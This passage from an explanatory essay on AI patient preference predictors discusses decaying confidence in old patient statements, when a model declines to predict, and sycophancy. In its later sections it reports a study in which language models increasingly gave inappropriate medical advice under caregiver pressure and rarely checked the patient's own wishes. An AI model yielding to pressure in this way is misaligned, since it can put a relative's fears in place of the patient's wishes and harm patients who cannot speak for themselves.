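A date tells Marta that a post is old but not how far to trust it. The formula from the section on past records gives a rough answer. If a is the chance that a statement was right when the patient made it, p is the chance of switching in any year, and n is the statement's age in years, the formula simplifies to

confidence = ½ + (a − ½)(1 − 2p)ⁿ.

This assumes that the patient is equally likely to switch in either direction and that there is no other evidence. If statements are 90% reliable and the chance of switching is 5% each year, confidence should be 86% for a one-year-old statement and about 57% for Stephan's seventeen-year-old remark, which is little better than chance. The table shows how much confidence depends on the switching rate.

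| Chance of switching each year | 1-year-old statement | 5-year-old statement | 17-year-old statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88% | 83% | 70% |
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 57% |
| 10% | 82% | 63% | 51% |

The 5% has some basis in the national US survey described earlier, in which nearly a quarter of older people reversed their answer about treatment in severe pain over six years. If every reversal was real, the rate was about 5% a year. If people misreported their preference 10% of the time, the real rate was under 2%. Neither figure would suit someone who is seriously ill, because many of the cancer patients changed their answers within a month.

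Repetition doesn't make old evidence much more useful. Fifty similar posts from seventeen years ago could make it certain that Stephan would have refused amputation then, but would raise confidence that he would refuse today only from 57% to 58%, because the remaining doubt is about what has happened since.

The calculation can also help decide which questions to repeat. If a new answer would be 90% reliable, asking again about the seventeen-year-old remark would yield about 0.52 bits of information about his current preference, compared with 0.28 for the one-year-old statement.

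The chance of switching isn't the same every year, though. Suppose Stephan's was 5% in most years but 20% in the year his grandchild Anya was born. Our confidence in a five-year-old post should then be 66% instead of 74%. Nobody knows whether 20% is right for him, but a constant rate leaves out any effect of her birth.

The formula also makes every old statement fade towards even odds, which is wrong when most people make the same choice. Suppose that only 20% of patients like Stephan would refuse a life-saving amputation, and that the difference between his chance of refusing and theirs shrinks by a tenth each year. Even if he would certainly have refused seventeen years ago, his chance of refusing now is about 33%, so he is now more likely to accept, although he has said nothing new.

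A P4 that discounts in this way gradually becomes a PPP, because its prediction depends more on what other people want as the patient's own words get older. That may be the most accurate approach, but it brings back the objection to group statistics that led to the P4. The screen should at least show how much of the prediction comes from the patient.

### When a model should decline to predict

A model could instead give no prediction when its evidence is too old. One natural standard is how accurately people judge a patient's wishes without the model. Surrogates match their relatives' wishes in about two-thirds of hypothetical scenarios, so a prediction that deserves 57% confidence would be more likely to mislead a surrogate than to help.

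If the switching rate were 5%, a cut-off of 70% would block a prediction based on Stephan's seventeen-year-old remark but allow one based on a five-year-old post. At 10%, it would block both, and nobody knows his rate. A hospital would do better to add simple rules that don't depend on the rate. For example, it could block predictions when the patient's last relevant statement came before a major illness or family event, or is more than two years old. The two-year limit is arbitrary, but staff can see it and argue about it.

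The model also has to be able to decline to answer when the patient's documents contain nothing relevant. Language models tend to answer anyway, so developers would need a separate check on the documents before the model generates anything. A retriever handles this better because it can return an empty list, although Marchegiani concedes that it might return unrelated passages instead.

Declining to predict can harm patients. McElfresh and colleagues write that when proxies go against a patient's wishes, they usually do so by continuing life-sustaining treatment. If a model makes no prediction whenever its evidence is old, some patients will receive treatment that even a weak prediction might have led their families to question. The loss could be greatest for people with no surrogate, whom Earp and colleagues consider among those with most to gain from a P4.

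So the model should at least report why it declined. For Stephan, it could show that his last relevant post is five years old, that there is nothing from after Anya's birth, and that the hospital has contact details for a support worker.

### Following the latest remark too readily

A system designed to avoid relying on old values can too readily accept whatever a patient said last. ACPAgent used only the participant's most recent set of answers, which was harmless in a workshop. In a hospital, the same design could let a patient's answers from one bad evening override years of consistent statements.

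Language models tend to give way to the person they are talking to, which is known as sycophancy. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested this with 450 cases about older adults, children and animals. A simulated caregiver asked a model for advice, then pressed for a worse option than clinical guidance supported, for up to five turns. The researchers counted how often models gave inappropriate advice in cases they had handled well when the caregiver expressed no preference.

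Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 7% of cases in its first reply, 42% by its second and 70% by its fifth. When the caregiver asked follow-up questions without pressing for anything, the rate by the fifth reply was 19%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, pressure raised the rate from 4% to 34%.

Another AI model judged the advice and may have exaggerated the effect of pressure. On a subset of conversations that two medical trainees also reviewed, pressure increased failures by 47 percentage points according to the AI judge's ratings, but by 20 and 17 points according to the trainees' ratings.

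In 112 of the cases about older adults, the researchers had either the patient or the patient's adult child express the same preference. Failures rose by almost the same amount, 35 points when the preference came from the patient and 33 when it came from the child. The models also seldom checked what the patient wanted. When a caregiver pressed for the worse option, they asked about the patient's preferences, or advised checking them, in only 13% of the replies where their advice first became inappropriate. In conversations where the advice stayed appropriate, they did so in 18% of final replies.

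These results are about medical advice, not records of preferences. A model may sometimes be right to yield to a patient, because a patient who understands the risks is entitled to choose an option that doctors think is worse. Yielding to a son or daughter without asking what the patient wants is much harder to justify. If a hospital let such a model update patients' records from conversations, the model could record a daughter's fear of an operation as her father's refusal.

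Instructions help only partly. Mishra and colleagues told models in the children's cases to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes. This instruction reduced the failure rate from 57% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol when caregivers pressed for the worse option in various emotional or practical styles.

A safer design would add each new remark to the record without deleting the old ones, and note who said it and when. If a patient gives a surprising answer, such as agreeing to resuscitation after always refusing it, staff should ask her again before treating it as a change.

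Stephan can't give a second answer while he is confused, but Marta can still add to his record. If Emily tells her that he had stopped dreading a prosthetic leg, Marta should record that as Emily's account and leave his own posts beside it. The entry should include today's date and the approximate date of the conversation Emily remembers.
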